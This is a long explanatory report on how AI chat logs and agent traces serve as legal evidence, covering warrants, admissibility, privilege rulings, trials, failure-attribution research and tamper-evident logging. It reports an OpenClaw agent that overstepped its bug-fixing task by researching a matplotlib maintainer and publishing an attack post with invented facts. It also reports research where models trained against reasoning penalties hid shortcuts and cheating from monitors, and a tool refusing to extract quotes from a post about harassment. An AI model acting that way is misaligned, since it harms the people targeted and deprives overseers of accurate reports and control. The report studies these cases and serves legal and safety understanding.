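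Providers usually hold a fuller copy of the chats. The first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data came to light in October 2025, in a Maine case that Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies as *U.S. v. Hoehner*. According to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and replies. The government then asked OpenAI whose account had produced them, and OpenAI returned a spreadsheet of data. The chats helped trace who ran the account and were not needed to show what the administrator intended.

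The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs such warrants. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers both prompts and answers. Courts have long treated traffic between a browser and a website's server as electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end. OpenAI's policy is to release user content only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's wording could allow release under a subpoena, which is easier to get. Whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot conversations is a separate question, which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as open.

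Parties to civil suits can also demand chat logs, and the largest demand so far came in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) reports that in November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. A more senior judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had accused the newspaper of manipulating ChatGPT to obtain the examples in its complaint, so the newspaper wanted to see how often the program reproduced its articles for ordinary users. Records like these can show how often a model does something, but not what a particular user wanted.

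This evidence can be lost if it isn't preserved quickly. OpenAI normally erases a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it, and in May 2025 the same court ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have discarded.

### Getting a log admitted

Malkin notes that no established rules standardise the admission of AI records. American judges therefore apply the general rules of evidence they already use for letters, emails and search histories.

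Whoever offers a log must first authenticate it, by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they say it is. If the log comes from the provider, a signed certificate from someone responsible for the provider's records is usually enough. A screenshot is easier to alter and may need a witness to vouch for it. The standard is low, and a certificate that meets it shows that the provider stored these words under this account, but not who entered the prompts. That may be the main dispute in a firm where eight people share a login, or where software sends prompts under the company's credentials.

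Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. This rule does not exclude most prompts, because prosecutors may use a defendant's own words and an instruction such as "find the strongest evidence" asserts nothing that could be true or false. A manager would have more difficulty introducing a favorable prompt, such as "we only use real studies", but could rely on an exception for statements about one's state of mind at the time.

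The model's answers are not hearsay on the usual view, because the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit used that reasoning to admit a location marker that Google Earth had placed on a map automatically. In any case, prosecutors rarely need an answer to be true. If the agent replied "no source found" to the manager, the relevant fact is that the manager received that reply.

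Sometimes a party does need the answer to be true, as Starbuck does with the chatbot's "admission" that Google had engineered it to defame him. In August 2025 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules published a proposal, Rule 707, for such evidence. It would require a party offering a machine's conclusion without an expert to show that the method behind it is reliable, as expert witnesses already must for their own methods. Public comment closed in February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It would hardly affect an ordinary prompt log, but it would apply if a prosecutor had a model analyze the manager's chats and offered the jury its conclusion on whether the manager meant to deceive.

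Heppner tried to keep his chats with Claude out of court. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he had used Claude to work through his legal strategy, and he later shared the results with his lawyers. He claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims in February 2026. According to Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls*, he did so because Claude is not a lawyer, the provider had warned users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data to the authorities, and Heppner had acted on his own initiative. Sharing the chats with his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

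On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. He refused to make a woman who was suing without a lawyer hand over her ChatGPT material. He treated it as work product and regarded the program as a tool, so typing into it did not disclose anything to her opponent. The results can be reconciled, since she was acting as her own lawyer, whereas Heppner had lawyers who had not asked for the chats. But the two judges disagreed about whether using a chatbot is like telling a third party, and higher courts will probably have to settle that.

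Neither ruling would help the supplement manager withhold the prompts that led to the posts, because the manager did not write them to prepare for a lawsuit. Heppner wrote his chats after he knew he was under investigation, so they are more direct evidence of how he planned to defend himself than of what he knew when the alleged fraud took place.

### What chats have proved so far

Chats helped to establish a motive in a Delaware contract case. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind *Subnautica*, for $500 million, and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. It also agreed that the two founders and the chief executive, Ted Gill, would keep operational control and could be dismissed only for cause. As the studio prepared to release a sequel that looked likely to trigger the extra payment, Krafton dismissed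 all three, saying that the game was not ready. After the former shareholders' representative sued, Krafton dropped that reason and said instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three had downloaded company data.

In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that Krafton's chief executive feared he had agreed to a "pushover" contract and consulted a chatbot, which Fortune (2026) identifies as ChatGPT, about a "takeover" strategy. She held that Krafton's later justifications were pretexts, reinstated Gill and extended the period in which the studio could earn the payment.

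The order of events made the chats persuasive. The chief executive asked how to take control of the studio, Krafton then did so, and its explanation changed once it was in court. It was already clear who had dismissed the executives. The judge also had more than 1,500 exhibits and eight live witnesses, and she needed only to find the facts more likely than not. Breach of contract does not require an intent to deceive, so the ruling is not a finding of fraud.

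Chats helped prosecutors less in the first Palisades Fire trial. Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, was accused of lighting a brush fire in Los Angeles on 1 January 2025. Prosecutors said that it had smouldered underground for a week before becoming the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that investigators obtained more than 40 search warrants and that their lead agent reviewed over 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT. The agent testified that Rinderknecht had used the chatbot as a diary. Rinderknecht had asked it why he was angry all the time and had it draw rich people enjoying themselves amid suffering and environmental ruin. Judge Anne Hwang told jurors that she had admitted the records as evidence of his possible motive, state of mind or intent, not as evidence that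 he had started the fire.

The jury deadlocked in June 2026, with ten of the twelve jurors in favour of acquittal (Ding and Weber, 2026, *Mistrial declared after jury deadlocks in arson trial*). One of the ten told reporters afterwards that she talks to ChatGPT all the time, and that it angered her to see prosecutors attack Rinderknecht for "just being human" (Futterman, 2026, *Palisades fire arson case ends in mistrial*). She also had other doubts, including about gaps in the mobile-phone data that placed him alone at the scene.

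Prosecutors tried Rinderknecht again in the autumn before a new jury, which convicted him on both counts on 20 November 2026. Ding (2026) reports in *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* that they organised the case more tightly and spent less time on his resentment of the rich. They kept one exchange with ChatGPT. While phoning 911 on the night of the fire, Rinderknecht had asked, "Are you at fault if a fire is lit because of your cigarettes?" He recorded his screen as he did so, and prosecutors said he was building an alibi. Someone honestly worried about a dropped cigarette might type the same words. The recording supports the prosecution's reading more than the words do, although someone who feared being blamed might also keep a record.

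A juror who initially favoured acquittal told the Associated Press that the strongest evidence was Rinderknecht's own testimony about being on the hill. The two trials differed in their juries, charges and presentation, so the change in outcome does not show how much the chats mattered.

Rinderknecht denied lighting the fire, and an angry diary is poor evidence of who lit a fire. In the Krafton case, nobody disputed what the company had done, only why. The supplement case is closer to Krafton's, because the posts exist and the open question is what the manager knew or wanted.

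A large archive also increases the risk that innocent exchanges will look incriminating. If one innocent exchange in a thousand looked sinister after a fire, someone with 8,000 exchanges would have about eight that a prosecutor could present at length. Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* reports that Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, told CNN the government wanted jurors "to read a man's mind through a search bar". At the first trial, Haney made the more specific point that investigators had found no searches about arson or how to start a fire. Such searches would have been much harder to explain away than general anger.

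### What the manager's log could show

If investigators obtain the manager's log from the provider, it should show the exact wording of each instruction, the account that sent it and the time. If the service keeps earlier versions of a prompt, the log will also show revisions, which may reveal more than any single instruction. For example, the manager might have typed "cite only published trials", got nothing back, deleted that line and tried again. Deleting the line and retrying is a deliberate step of the sort that *Global-Tech* requires for wilful blindness, and a jury would find it hard to attribute to carelessness.

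Even the timestamp on a search can mislead. In the murder trials of Karen Read in Massachusetts, lawyers disputed when a witness had searched Google for how long it takes to die in the cold. The phone data showed a time of 2.27 a.m., hours before anyone found the body. Prosecution experts said the witness had opened the browser tab at that time and made the search later that morning.

A log can show that a warning appeared, but usually not that anyone read it unless the person replied. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports testimony that Rinderknecht cursed at ChatGPT when it told him the scenes he wanted were too violent, which he could hardly have done without reading the message. If the supplement manager replied to "no source found" with "try harder, I need a trial by Friday", the log would show that the manager knew the search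 had failed, but not quite that the manager expected the agent to make up a trial.

Logs are weakest as evidence of sincerity. People ask chatbots things out of curiosity or for a story they are writing, and someone who expects an investigation can write prompts for investigators to find, as prosecutors said Rinderknecht did. An instruction to "make sure every claim is accurate" could be sincere or written as cover. What the manager did when earlier posts turned out to be false would be better evidence than the instruction.

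In an automated pipeline, the manager may not have written the text that reached the model, because software often adds standing instructions or rewrites a request before passing it on. The provider's log then records what the firm's program sent, and recovering what the manager typed requires the firm's own agent trace.

### A replay test and a worked example

If the log contains only the manager's one-line instruction and the invented trial, an expert might try a replay test, running the saved instruction many times and counting how often it yields an invented trial. If that happens in 30 runs out of 100, the manager's claim that the agent made up the trial without being asked to is quite believable. The same result makes it harder to call the invention a freak accident, which matters if the charge is recklessness and the manager had seen it happen before.

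But replaying the complete input cannot distinguish an honest manager from a dishonest one. The model receives only text and settings, so if two managers send it the same ones, it will invent trials at the same rate for both, whatever each manager hopes. A replay can bear directly on intent only when part of the input is missing and experts have to estimate which kind of manager was more likely to have sent the missing part.

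Suppose the manager attached notes to the instruction and the firm has lost them. Experts write one set of notes that an honest manager might have attached and another that a dishonest manager might have, such as a hint that nobody will check the citations. They run the agent many times with each set. It invents a trial in 30 per cent of the honest runs and 90 per cent of the dishonest ones, so an invented trial is three times as likely if the manager was dishonest. Investigators later notice that a "no source found" warning in the provider's copy of the log is missing from the firm's copy, and find that the manager deleted it. They judge the deletion ten times as likely if the manager was dishonest.

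Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, can combine these figures. It multiplies the odds before a piece of evidence by how much likelier that evidence is on one account than on the other. All the numbers here are made up, including the starting 20 per cent chance of dishonest intent.

| Evidence | How much likelier if the manager was dishonest | Odds of dishonest to honest | Probability of dishonest intent |
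|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known beforehand | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The agent produced an invented trial | 3 times | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The manager deleted the warning | 10 times | 30 to 4 | 88% |

The replay test alone leaves the manager more likely honest than not. A dishonest manager would have got an invented trial nine times out of ten, but so would nearly a third of honest managers, who are assumed at the outset to be four times as numerous. The deletion accounts for most of the rise in the probability of dishonesty to 88 per cent. At that level, a customer suing on the balance of probabilities would win on this point, but a criminal jury should still acquit because there is about one chance in eight that the manager was honest.

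### Why the figure is unreliable

The log does not provide the starting probability. On the same evidence, a juror who started at 5 per cent would end at 61 per cent, and one who started at 50 per cent would end at 97 per cent.

The replay figures depend on running the same model. Providers often update and withdraw models, so an expert who tests the instruction a year later may have to use a newer version. Improvements in the model can make the manager look worse. Suppose the newer version invents a trial in 5 per cent of honest runs and 85 per cent of dishonest ones. The ratio rises from 3 to 17, and the probability after the replay test alone rises from 43 to 81 per cent, though nothing about the manager has changed. The agent's web searches will also return different pages. Small samples add more uncertainty, because three inventions in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about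 7 to 65 per cent.

Whoever writes the "honest" and "dishonest" notes also has a lot of control over the answer, and the other side may not see the attempts that went badly. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California let the authors' lawyers withhold ChatGPT tests they had not relied on in their complaint, reasoning that the prompts reflected the lawyers' own thinking. A party in the supplement case might argue for the same protection. An expert who testified about a replay would still have to defend the method under the reliability test for expert evidence.

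No experiment supports the tenfold figure for the deletion, and the right figure depends on the circumstances. Hayes (2026), in *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use*, reports testimony that shortly after investigators served a search warrant, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to delete all his video messages from iCloud. That timing makes an innocent reason harder to believe. If the manager deleted all old chats every month, deleting the warning would mean very little. If the figure is three instead of ten, the final probability falls from 88 to 69 per cent.

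The two pieces of evidence may also overlap. Multiplying their ratios is correct only if the second, tenfold ratio compares honest and dishonest managers who had all already received an invented trial. Suppose instead that it compares all honest managers with all dishonest ones, and that the warning appears only in runs where the agent finds nothing and then invents a trial. Every manager who deletes a warning has then received an invented trial, so the tenfold ratio already includes the threefold one. Counting the invention once gives odds of 10 to 4, or a probability of 71 per cent.

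In *People v. Collins* (1968), California's Supreme Court reversed a robbery conviction because of arithmetic of this kind. The prosecutor had called a mathematics instructor to explain how to multiply probabilities, then suggested figures for features of the robbers, including a yellow car, a beard and a moustache. Multiplying them gave a one in 12 million chance that a random couple would match. The court objected that nobody had produced evidence for the figures, and that men with beards often have moustaches too, so the probabilities couldn't simply be multiplied. A prosecutor with the supplement firm's log would be wiser to leave out the calculation and prove when the manager deleted the warning and what the manager did with the posts afterwards.

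## Agent records, and the agent that attacked a software maintainer

A prompt log records the exchange between a user and a model. An agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one job, and between calls it searches the web, runs commands and posts messages. The agent trace is the time-stamped record of these steps. If the supplement manager types one sentence on Monday and a false post appears on Thursday, investigators need the trace to explain how the post came about.

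### What a trace contains and who holds it

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected unusually complete traces for research on debugging. Each trace records the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design. For every step, it also names the agent that acted and gives that agent's full input and output, along with the raw results from any tools. The scheme has no separate field for a person's approval. Lawyers would want one, though programmers can often find a bug without it.

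Working agents rarely keep all of this in one place. OpenClaw, an open-source program released in early 2026, lets people run an agent on their own computer. The program stores its data there, with no central server, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). *The Lobster in the Machine*, a United Nations University article, explains that the program connects the user's messaging apps and tools to a model that runs elsewhere. Every thirty minutes by default, the agent reads a checklist and decides whether anything needs doing, so it can act overnight without a new instruction.

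| Part of the trace | What it records | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | The agent's role, character and limits | The operator. The provider also receives the text if the software sends it with each request |
| Scheduled tasks | What the agent does without a new instruction, and how often | The operator |
| Messages | What the operator and the agent wrote to each other | The operator and the messaging service |
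| Model calls | The full text that the model received and returned | The operator, if the software saves it, and the provider for as long as it keeps copies |
| Written reasoning | Text that the model generates on its way to an answer | The provider. Some providers give the operator only a summary |
| Tool use | Commands, searches, posts and their results | The operator, and outside websites for whatever reached them |
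| Approvals | Who allowed which step, and when | The operator, if the system asks for approval at all |

The operator holds most of the agent's trace and is often the party it could harm most. Outsiders normally see only what the agent did in public.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a widely used, volunteer-maintained Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to the library's code through its account, crabby-rathbun, on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software. The agent was responding to a task that the project had marked as a good one for beginners, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the proposal (Willison, 2026).

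In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had described the task and measured the likely gain himself, which took longer than making the change would have. He wanted newcomers to have something easy to practise on, and the project required a human to be involved in new code contributions.

The agent then looked up Shambaugh's record as a contributor, published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him on its own website, and linked to it from the closed request. The post accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent described its steps. It had found that Shambaugh's own 25 per cent speed-up had gone into the library while the agent's 36 per cent speed-up had not, and it called this hypocrisy. One heading reads "Counterattack", and a label above a list of commands reads "Research the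 target".

Shambaugh used GitHub's public data to find that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

### What the operator disclosed

The operator, who had let the agent run for six days after the attack, came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduces much of the operator's statement. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to schedule its own checks of GitHub and to blog often about its work.

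The operator said they gave the agent very little guidance. Typical messages were "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and said they told the agent only "you should act more professional" when it passed on the negative reaction.

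One sentence of the denial reads, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not", but a cross-examiner would ask about the sentence.

The operator also published the agent's configuration file, called SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default version begins by stating that the agent is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". This version described the agent as "important" and included the line "Your a scientific programming God!" (the misspelling could be the operator's or the agent's). Other instructions were to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down: "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The file also contained restraints, including a preference for "charm over cruelty". A section headed "The Only Real Rule" read: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

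Nothing in the file mentions retaliation or false statements, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it looked. Getting a model to misbehave often takes elaborate tricks to bypass its safeguards, and he found none in this file.

The agent may have written part of the file, because the default text invites it to make edits. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed. A dated history of the file would show whether a person or the agent added them, but only the final version is public.

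### Three explanations

Shambaugh considers three accounts of how the attack came about and puts rough odds on each.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted autonomously, without the operator directing or approving the post. The agent already had a blog and the means to publish to it. The research and the long posts came too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. They contained invented facts and many features typical of AI prose, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent wrote on GitHub that corrective guidance came only after the incident. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not suggest trolling, and nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral. Shambaugh is unsure whether the operator wrote the combative lines in the configuration file or the agent added them over time,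 and suspects a mixture.

Shambaugh puts the probability that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it, at 20 per cent. Nobody can verify the operator's anonymous statement, and the operator could have made up both the statement and the file. There are no records of the agent's activity beyond GitHub, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. The operator may have wanted attention, and waited six days before apologising half-heartedly. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within a couple of hours of the story going viral, though Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders were more likely to be responsible than the operator.

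The remaining 5 per cent covers the possibility that a human was posing as an agent. No agent was known to have done anything like this before. Shambaugh also cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people pretending to be bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

Much of the evidence for autonomy shows only that a machine wrote the post. An agent ordered to hit back would also have worked through the night, written quickly and invented facts. The evidence that nobody gave the order comes mainly from the operator, who has a reason to deny giving it, and from the agent's comments, which are confused. In one, the agent wrote that "MJ" had deployed it and given it guidance, but it also used that name for its own account. The apology and the absence of further attacks support autonomy a little, but a nervous operator might have insisted on both.

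Others were more sceptical before the operator came forward. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said there was no way to know whether the agent was acting autonomously. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* said a mixture of generated text and human intervention was likely.

Shambaugh argues that the answer matters less than people think, because harassment that is easy to produce and impossible to trace is dangerous either way. That is a fair point about policy, but a court would have to decide which account was true. On his figures, the chance that a human wanted the attack is 25 per cent, which is too low even for a civil claim that depends on intent.

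### Intent, recklessness or neither

*Acting with AI*, whose author Yiheng Yao proposed four questions to ask of a log, uses this incident as one of its test cases.

The first question is whether a human set an overall goal. The operator did, by telling the agent to find bugs, fix them, respond to comments and blog about it. The second is whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful one. Shaming a maintainer into accepting code could be a means of getting it accepted, but *Two Hours of War* also lists building a case for "AI contributor rights" among the next steps, and nobody is known to have asked for that. The third is whether the agent had the necessary permissions. It did, since it had its own accounts and website. The fourth is whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. By the operator's account it did, because no human read its claims about a real person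 before it published them.

*Acting with AI* therefore treats the incident in stages. The operator delegated a lawful task, the agent drifted from it when it wrote the attack, and a fault in the system's design or setup let the agent publish the attack without review. The developer might be liable for that fault, because permission to reply to people does not include permission to defame them.

None of this proves purpose or knowledge. There is no known instruction to attack anyone, and the agent's configuration file, if genuine, included an instruction not to be nasty.

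Recklessness is arguable. The most damaging message is "You respond, dont ask me", which the operator sent to stop the agent from bringing comments to them. If the agent had already insulted somebody, that reply would look like a conscious decision to accept the risk. But the operator quoted it from memory, without a date, and a busy person would also tell a program to stop asking and do its job. For the same reason, the message falls short of wilful blindness, which would require the operator to have thought such an attack highly probable.

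The operator's conduct looks worse in the six days after publication, because the agent had told the operator about the reaction and the operator could have read the post and taken it down. That knowledge came too late to prove fault at publication, but it would count against the operator if the agent had repeated the claims.

Negligence fits the record best. Shambaugh would probably be a private figure in a defamation suit, so he might not need to prove more than negligence. He would still have to identify false statements of fact, and much of the post was opinion about his motives. Calling a reviewer insecure is not normally defamation in the United States, but making up something the reviewer did could be.

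### An article about the attack, with invented quotations

On Friday 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. One was a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

Shambaugh guessed that an AI tool had failed to open his blog, which blocks automated readers, and had made up something plausible. The reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, gave a different explanation. Edwards had tried to extract exact quotations from the post with an experimental tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT "to understand why", according to the statement quoted by Pixel Envy. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated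 Quotes* reports that Edwards, who was working from bed with a fever, ended up with a paraphrase and mistook it for Shambaugh's own words. On that account, ChatGPT had received the real text, and the error came from treating its paraphrase as a quotation.

Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day. Its editor apologized in *Editor's Note* (2026), which called the quotations "fabricated" and "generated by an AI tool". Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month.

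Edwards's account describes a careless mistake, and the surrounding facts fit it. A reporter who wanted to invent quotations would be unlikely to attribute them to a blog that anyone could check, written by someone who was already answering questions from the press. The ChatGPT conversation would be stronger evidence, because it would show what Edwards asked for and whether the reply looked like quotation. Even if Edwards had noticed the changes to the quotations, that would not necessarily have been actual malice. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that knowingly altering a quotation does not amount to knowledge of falsity unless the change materially alters its meaning.

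### Finding the step that went wrong

Investigators with a complete trace still have to work out which step caused the harm. Computer scientists study a version of this problem called failure attribution, in which they use the record of a team of agents failing at a task to identify the agent and the step responsible.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first standard test of how well models can identify the agent and step that caused a failure. Human experts marked the decisive mistake in failed runs from 127 systems, and models then tried to find it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best results were 53.5 per cent accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent in identifying the step, and that some methods did worse than guessing.

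Who&When includes only what the agents wrote, not what they received. Chen and colleagues judged that this made reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of its cases. They included both outputs and inputs in their own 220 failed runs, and measured how much accuracy fell when they hid the inputs and configuration.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in October that newer models do better even on the old test. The table gives their best result in each column, not always from the same model.

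| Test | Found the agent | Found the step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Who&When runs averaging 9 steps | 67% | 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Who&When runs averaging 29 steps | 82% | 39% |

The figures for the longer runs appear to rest on only 28 traces, so 39 per cent would mean 11 correct answers. A model that picks the wrong step more than half the time in a 29-step run is still no basis for testimony about an agent that ran for 59 hours, though it could help an expert decide where to start reading.

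Human experts do not always agree either. When Chen and colleagues' annotators worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

This is difficult partly because researchers define the responsible step differently. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the supplement firm's case, that is the step where the writing agent invented the trial. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch such errors and missed one, they blame that agent, which here is the checking agent. Neither rule can be used to blame the manager,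 because both apply only to the agents' steps.

*ReCast* (2026) describes a newer test, Who&When Pro, that avoids some of this argument. Its makers inserted a known error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed, so they know what caused each failure. Causes are harder to isolate in real disputes. In the attack on Shambaugh, the configuration file, the order not to ask and the model's own draft may all have been necessary.

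There is also no "failed task" to explain when an agent publishes exactly what it set out to publish. Failure attribution could find the step at which a false trial entered the supplement posts, but it could not show whether the manager was hoping for one.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models generate reasoning text before they answer, and a lawyer reading a trace would naturally look there for an explanation. If the supplement agent had written "no trial exists, but the user wants one, so I will create it", nobody would need to guess where the trial came from.

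However, a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic put hints to the answers in test questions and looked at cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases.

Training can make the omissions worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google (October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model had become more honest. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Similarly, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior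 and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had reported that a model they penalised for writing about cheating learned to hide its plans and kept cheating.

The problem is probably growing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

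Zheng and colleagues found a related gap in small models, between the information a model holds and what it writes down. They trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from a model's internal numbers. For one model, the classifier succeeded in 48 per cent of the shorter runs, while the model's own written answers were right in 14 per cent at best.

So the absence of a plan to deceive in an agent's reasoning is weak evidence that a step was innocent. A stated plan to deceive is stronger evidence of how the falsehood arose, especially if the agent carries it out in the next step. It is not evidence of the operator's state of mind unless the operator saw it. The trace may show that they did if the software displayed the reasoning and the operator replied. An account that an agent writes afterwards, as in *Two Hours of War*, is less reliable than either, though GitHub's own records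 can confirm the actions it lists.

### Altered and missing records

An operator can edit a trace held on the operator's own machine. Tamper-evident logging makes later edits detectable. The software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each entry together with the fingerprint before it:

h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub>, entry<sub>n</sub>)

Here H is a function that anyone can compute, but nobody can practicably find a different entry that gives the same result. If the supplement manager deletes the warning "no source found" from entry 40, the fingerprints of entry 40 and every later entry no longer match. The manager could recompute them all, so the software must regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the firm, who can later show that the chain has changed.

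The method proves only that nobody has altered the entries since the software recorded them. It cannot reveal an unlogged conversation, such as a phone call in which the manager told a colleague to get a trial from somewhere. It would have helped with MJ Rathbun's configuration file if the log had also recorded whether the operator or the agent made each edit.

Yao would require whoever controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. Yao would also let courts presume that missing logs were unfavourable, and would treat gaps as evidence of a defective design.

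Existing American law is less favourable to claimants. In federal civil suits, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have kept for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve, and cannot replace. A judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of them. If the loss was careless, the judge can do no more than necessary to cure the harm it caused. Some state courts go further. New York courts allow an adverse inference for negligent loss if the other side shows that the records would have supported its case.

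The federal rule also applies only to records that once existed, so it favors the least careful operators, those who never turned logging on. A claimant could still argue that running a publishing agent without logs was negligent, and Yao's proposal would make that argument easier.

In a criminal trial, jurors may treat a defendant's deliberate destruction of records as a sign of guilt, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime. Otherwise, missing logs do not fill a gap in the prosecution's evidence. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies a set of accountability questions to OpenClaw and to this incident. Similarly, where its three public sources showed no sign of a problem, it recorded "not detected" instead of concluding that there was none.

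MJ Rathbun's operator would have a duty to preserve records once a lawsuit was reasonably foreseeable, perhaps when Shambaugh's first post about the attack spread. Wiping the virtual machine after that could support an inference of intent to hide something. Using several providers would not support that inference, since the operator began doing so before there was any dispute and may have done it for privacy. But no single company's files would be enough to reconstruct the model calls, so investigators would need to identify every provider and reach each one before it deleted its copies.

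## Tracing agents and reposting bots to the people who run them

Nobody can demand an agent's records without knowing whose agent it is. MJ Rathbun's operator eventually came forward, but an operator with more to lose probably would not, and the victim of a false post usually starts with only the post. Researchers and companies have developed ways to find out who ran an account and, less reliably, whether a person was directing it. Proving fraud or defamation also requires showing what that person knew or wanted.

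### What a posting schedule can show

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, became famous within days of its launch in January 2026. Its agents founded a religion, discussed their own consciousness and published manifestos against humanity. It was unclear how much of this they had come up with on their own. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and 404 Media reported that an exposed database let people post as any agent.

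Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined when each account posted, using 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first fourteen days. The site's agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes them on a schedule, and Moltbook's instructions told them to check in every four hours or more. An agent that no one prompts should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person who prompts it whenever they have an idea will make the intervals uneven.

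Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Because it is a ratio, it can compare an account that posts every four hours with one that posts once a day. Two invented accounts, each with five posts and so four gaps, show how it works:

| Gaps (hours) | Average gap | Squared differences from the average | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
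|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 8 | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 9 | √(12 ÷ 4) = 1.73 | 1.73 ÷ 5 = 0.35 |
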